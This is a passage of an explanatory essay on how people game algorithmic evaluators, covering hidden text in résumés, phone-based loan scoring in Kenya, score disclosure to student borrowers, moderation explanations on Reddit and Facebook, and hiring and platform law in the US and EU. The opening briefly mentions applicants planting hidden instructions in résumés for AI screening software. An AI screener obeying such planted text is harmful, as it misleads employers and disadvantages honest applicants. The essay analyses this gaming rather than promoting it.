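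A sense of unfairness is also common. Only 8% of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey thought AI screening made hiring fairer. Fame Razak, a consultant who added hidden instructions to his résumé, told the New York Times that if recruiters could use AI, "then surely it's OK for me". Tom Oliver, who did the same, said that no human was reviewing the applications, which is closer to a folk theory. Both men spoke after getting caught, so their reasons may be excuses as much as causes.

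Hiding text in a résumé makes sense only if the applicant thinks software will read what the recruiter can't see, so neither stakes nor unfairness can explain it. This kind of gaming therefore requires a belief about software, at least when the applicant knows the text is there. The belief isn't sufficient, because about two-thirds of job seekers think AI has rejected them and only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text. It can also be true, since inserted self-promotion can sometimes work.

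The experiments on the AI assessment effect give better evidence that beliefs influence behavior, but participants chose what to emphasize, which most people find easier than lying. When creators use coded spelling, the effects of belief and unfairness are hard to separate, because the creators believe that the filter will treat them unfairly.

The most plausible account is that pressure and resentment make people more willing to game an evaluator, and their theory of the evaluator determines how they do it. Researchers could test this by having people apply for real paid work and randomly varying what they hear about the software, how much the job pays and whether the process seems fair. They would then count false claims and hidden text in the applications instead of asking applicants about them. If this account is right, an applicant who learns that a trick is useless will stop using it,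 but she may look for another if she is desperate enough.

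## Do feedback and disclosed rules make people adapt more honestly?

An applicant who learns that a trick is useless still needs some idea of what would work. An evaluator can help by showing her the result (such as a score of 52), giving her a reason (such as too little experience), or publishing the rule (for instance, that experience counts for 80% of the score and the pass mark is 60). The best tests of these kinds of help come from lending and social media, not hiring.

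### Showing borrowers their scores

In June 2015 Sallie Mae, a US student loan company, began letting its borrowers see their FICO scores for free. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) used the launch to run an experiment with more than 400,000 borrowers. They randomly assigned about 90% to get a quarterly email saying that an updated score was available. The rest got no email but could still find their scores on the company's website. The emails didn't contain the score, so borrowers had to log in to see it, along with the range of possible scores and two reason codes.

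During the first year, 32% of the borrowers who got emails looked at the page, compared with 24% of the others. After that year, the emailed borrowers were 0.7 percentage points less likely to have an account at least 30 days overdue, a relative drop of 4%. Their scores were 0.7 points higher on average. The effects largely lasted through the second year.

These averages are small partly because most people who got the emails never looked at the page. Only about 8 in 100 looked because of the emails. Assuming the emails affected only those people, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that seeing the page made them 9 percentage points less likely to pay late and raised their scores by about 8 points. But an email from a lender might also remind people who never log in to pay a bill, which would make these estimates too high. A separate group of about 37,000 borrowers got only the first three emails,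 and a year after their emails stopped, they were doing as well as those who still received them. So borrowers didn't need constant reminders, though a single early reminder could have led some of them to set up automatic payments.

Paying on time is honest adaptation. A small share of the borrowers answered a survey a year later. Those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their own scores but, surprisingly, were no better than the others at identifying actions that improve creditworthiness.

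The borrowers therefore seem to have improved their behavior without forming a more accurate theory of how the score works. Someone who thought her score was 720 and learns it is 640 has a reason to be more careful, and she already knows that lenders dislike late payments. She may still believe that leaving part of her card bill unpaid will raise her score. Showing people their results can be enough to improve their behavior when the obvious response is also the right one, as it usually is with late bills, but a job applicant who learns that she scored 52 has no equally obvious next step.

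### Explaining why a post disappeared

A reason should help more in such cases, because it tells the person what to change. Reddit communities mostly moderate themselves, and their moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Many of the explanations taught users about the community's norms. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

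This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the explanations caused the improvement. Moderators chose when to give them. They may have given them more often to newcomers who had made an honest mistake than to obvious trolls, and those newcomers would probably have broken fewer rules afterwards anyway. Jhaver and colleagues used statistical models to account for differences between users, but these can adjust only for differences recorded in the data.

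A drop in removals clearly reflects honest adaptation only if it happens because users follow the rules. Removals can also fall because users post less often or learn to word forbidden posts so that moderators miss them.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion survey, found that people who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. Explanations on Reddit are often public, so other users can see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) followed 5.9 million users of two large communities over 13 months and found that those who saw explanations given to others later posted more than similar users who hadn't. Neither result shows that anyone's posts followed the rules more closely.

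Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used a better design for establishing cause and effect, called regression discontinuity. They studied 412 million Facebook comments, which Facebook's software had scored for how likely they were to break the rules. The software acts on comments that score above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are almost the same, so a sudden difference in what the commenters do next is probably due to the moderation.

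Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in shorter threads, even by other people in the conversation. People whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards, and this effect lasted longer than the drop in how much they commented. Hiding comments instead of deleting them had small effects that could be due to chance.

The Facebook study supports a causal claim about removing comments, while the Reddit study examines explanations but supports only a correlation. A platform could test whether explanations have a causal effect by randomly sending either a detailed explanation or a bare notice each time it removes a post. People would then check whether later posts followed the rules, including posts the platform's filter had passed, because otherwise the researchers would count successful evasion as good behavior.

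### Paying people to look rich

Publishing the whole rule gives people the most information and the most help with gaming it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured what happens when an evaluator does this. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how each person used the phone, such as when they called or texted, but not what they said. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders who use applicants' phone activity to decide on small loans. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people instead.

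In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. Some were told only that. Others also saw the formula, such as a fixed sum, minus a small amount for every ten texts sent, plus a larger amount for every ten calls made. Björkegren and colleagues rounded the numbers because focus groups had shown that people struggled with decimals, and they added sliders that showed how much each change would pay.

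People who had to guess the formula often guessed wrong. The formula for high earners rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who didn't know this made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Across all the characteristics the app tried to predict, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with about three-quarters when participants could see the formula.

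This is unusually direct evidence about folk theories, because the researchers knew the true rule and participants had money at stake. Participants did worse than chance at deciding whether to call more or less, which suggests that many shared the same mistaken idea of how a rich or intelligent person uses a phone.

Disclosure made the Kenyan participants' responses more accurate, but not more honest. The researchers were paying for characteristics that a week of phone use could hardly change. Making ten extra calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so almost the only way to respond was to game the formula. By contrast, a borrower who learns that late payments count against her can pay on time, and the lender gains a more reliable customer. The participants had no comparable way to improve, so the experiment can't show whether people choose gaming or real improvement when both are possible.

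### A rule that expects gaming

Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether a better rule could survive disclosure. They first paid participants to change one habit at a time, such as the number of texts they sent, to find out how hard each was to fake. Their model assumes that each further change takes more effort than the last. If a rule pays $\beta$ for each extra action, and $c$ measures how quickly the effort rises, a person will change her behavior by

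$$\Delta x=\frac{\beta}{c}$$

because beyond that point another action would cost her more than it pays.

Texts were about 14 times easier to fake than calls ($c$ was 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls). The standard rule for high earners deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent and paid about 0.6 cents for each call. The model predicts that a person who knew the rule would send 11 fewer texts a week but make only one or two more calls.

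The alternative rule picks the weights that will fit best after everyone has reacted to them, whereas a standard method picks those that best fit people's normal behavior. For high earners, the alternative rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the deduction for each text by nearly three-quarters, which would lead people to drop about three texts instead of 11.

The researchers judged each rule by the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what it paid people and what it should have paid them, given their true characteristics:

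| | Participants didn't know the rule | Participants knew the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that expects gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23% (plausible range about 11% to 35%). When the rule designed to anticipate gaming was published, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule kept secret (about 1% to 18%), so disclosure added less than half as much error. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), reported increases of 17% and 6%. The evidence that the new rule performs better under disclosure is fairly solid when the researchers pool all the characteristics (p = 0.021), but for income alone the difference could easily be chance.

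The new rule didn't make anyone more honest either. It reduced the reward for the easiest kinds of gaming, so gaming did less damage. That still helps people who don't game, because a lender with a more accurate rule will less often mistake them for people who do.

### Which rules can people understand?

A published rule is little use to people who can't work out what it means for them. In a study by Popowski and colleagues, participants learned to predict how 25 algorithms ranked a feed. The researchers propose that people can predict an algorithm if it is available, compact and aligned.

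An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind. People think of likes because they see them under every post, but few would think of counting commas. It is compact if a person can treat it as one idea. Likes, replies and retweets fit together as "engagement", whereas a mixture of likes, politeness and recency has no familiar name. It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. People agree on which of two posts is newer, but they disagree about which is funnier, so an algorithm that ranks posts by humor may not match a particular person's judgment.

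Participants' predictions were about 80% accurate or better for each of the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and at most 62% accurate for each of the other 20. Meeting only one or two of the conditions gave no detectable advantage. The complexity of the software mattered much less. People could predict how a large language model would rate the quality of writing, but not a ranking by the number of words like "I" and "my", which a few lines of code could produce.

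Participants had more trouble finding the right idea than applying it. Those whose description matched their algorithm completely were right 97.5% of the time. People who couldn't find the right idea turned to familiar ones, and 44% of those whose algorithm ignored engagement thought engagement played a part. More than 50 participants added factors to their theory after getting answers wrong during practice, and people with such theories rarely explained how the factors combined. A theory like "views, retweets, the date and whether it mentions Trump" can explain almost any ranking, so more feedback can't easily refute it.

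Telling people the rule should help most when it is simple but hard to guess, like the comma rule. This is an inference from Popowski and colleagues' results, since they didn't tell anyone the rule. Disclosure also won't fix every problem. An employer might announce that its software rewards clear writing, which is simple and easy to think of, but applicants could still fail if the software measures clarity differently from how they judge it. Few applicants could use a complete list of 200 factors with exact weights, given how often people misjudge even four weights on a bar chart.

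Rules that people can understand also tend to be easier to game. In Kenya, complex habits, such as how much a person's call lengths varied, were harder to fake than simple ones, such as average call length. An evaluator that relies on complex habits may be harder to game, but it will also be harder for an honest person to follow.

### What applicants ask for

Applicants may want an explanation even if it doesn't help them improve. The 1,919 job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that they would choose a system.

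| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued an explanation, but they valued having a human involved about twice as much. The value they placed on a review or an explanation hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 30%. If they wanted a review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. They may see reviews and explanations as a matter of respect. They may also doubt that a company with a bad system would run a good review, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

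The choices were hypothetical, and job seekers gave up nothing by choosing a feature, whereas a real review takes time and may fail. The study also measured what job seekers want, not how they would behave, so it can't show that applicants who get an explanation cheat less. It does suggest that an employer can't satisfy applicants with accuracy alone.

### What the law requires

US lenders already have to provide two of the three remedies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the reasons for the decision. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Neither law requires the lender or FICO to publish the scoring formula.

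In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives people who post online a similar right. A platform that removes a post, or makes it less visible, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must generally tell the user what facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. An unannounced shadowban for breaking the platform's terms is therefore normally unlawful. But the duty doesn't cover a post that reaches few people only because the algorithm predicts little interest. A creator who hears nothing still can't be certain that the audience ignored her, because the platform may have broken the law or classified its decision as ordinary ranking.

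The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors their recommendation systems use and why some matter more than others. They don't have to give exact weights, so a platform can comply with a description about as general as the one Google publishes for search.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives European job applicants some protection by restricting important decisions made entirely by software. When the law allows such decisions, people generally have the right to human intervention and to contest the result, and the law requires "meaningful information about the logic" involved. An employer may avoid the restriction if a person makes the real decision, which is hard for an applicant to check.

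The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that filters job applications or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Employers and lenders will have to arrange human oversight and tell people that they are using such a system. People seriously harmed by a decision will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk list, so applicants probably can't count on it before December 2027.

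New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and notify candidates. Employers must explain in the notice how to request an alternative process, but they don't have to offer one. An audit may protect applicants as a group, but an applicant can't learn from it why the software rejected her. Job seekers in the experiment also valued an audit less than any other feature.

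### Should evaluators keep their rules secret?

The strongest argument for secrecy is that gaming can do real harm. An early version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a study of a Colombian welfare program whose local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified. The manipulation that followed sent ineligible people money equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

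Disclosure can also favor people who are good at gaming over people who need or deserve the benefit. In the Kenyan experiment, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change the measured habits as someone at the 10th. If a lender publishes a rule that rewards phone habits, some of its loans will go to the best manipulators instead of the safest borrowers.

But secrecy works best against people who don't try hard to break it. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender's phone-based loan decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out enough of the algorithm to take $30,000 in a day, then disappeared. Honest borrowers won't go to that much trouble, so they will guess, and the Kenyan participants who had to guess mostly changed their behavior in the wrong direction. Secrecy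 can therefore mislead the customers a lender wants while leaving it exposed to the most determined cheats.

The 23% loss from disclosure also comes from comparing a public rule with one that stayed mostly secret. Each challenge in Kenya lasted a week, and after showing a participant the formula for a characteristic, the researchers never again asked that person to guess it. A real lender uses its rule for months, and borrowers talk to each other. As they learn the rule, the lender's losses under secrecy approach those under disclosure, and the lender may not notice until the losses arrive. Many companies respond by regularly retraining their software on recent behavior. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining performed as well as the rule designed to anticipate gaming after about four rounds, but in other settings it can cycle without settling on a stable rule.

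Companies can also disclose some rules and keep others secret. Publishing a license requirement gives people a reason to get the license or not to apply, while publishing the settings of a hidden-text detector would mainly help people who want to hide text. Anyone defending secrecy should therefore identify the detail that people could exploit and explain why they couldn't just as easily respond to it by improving. Companies that keep everything secret have rarely done this for the parts of their rules that reward experience, skill or paying on time.

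The hardest cases are signals like phone habits, which predict something useful but can be changed without making people better borrowers. A lender could give these signals less weight, as Björkegren and colleagues did, or first test disclosure on a small group. The researchers predicted from their early data that the rule designed to account for gaming would, once disclosed, have an error 9.8% higher than that of the standard rule kept secret, close to the 9.3% they later measured. They were much less accurate about the standard rule, whose error they expected to reach $7.78 once people knew the formula. It reached only $4.64, so a lender that relied on the prediction alone would have greatly overestimated the harm from disclosure.
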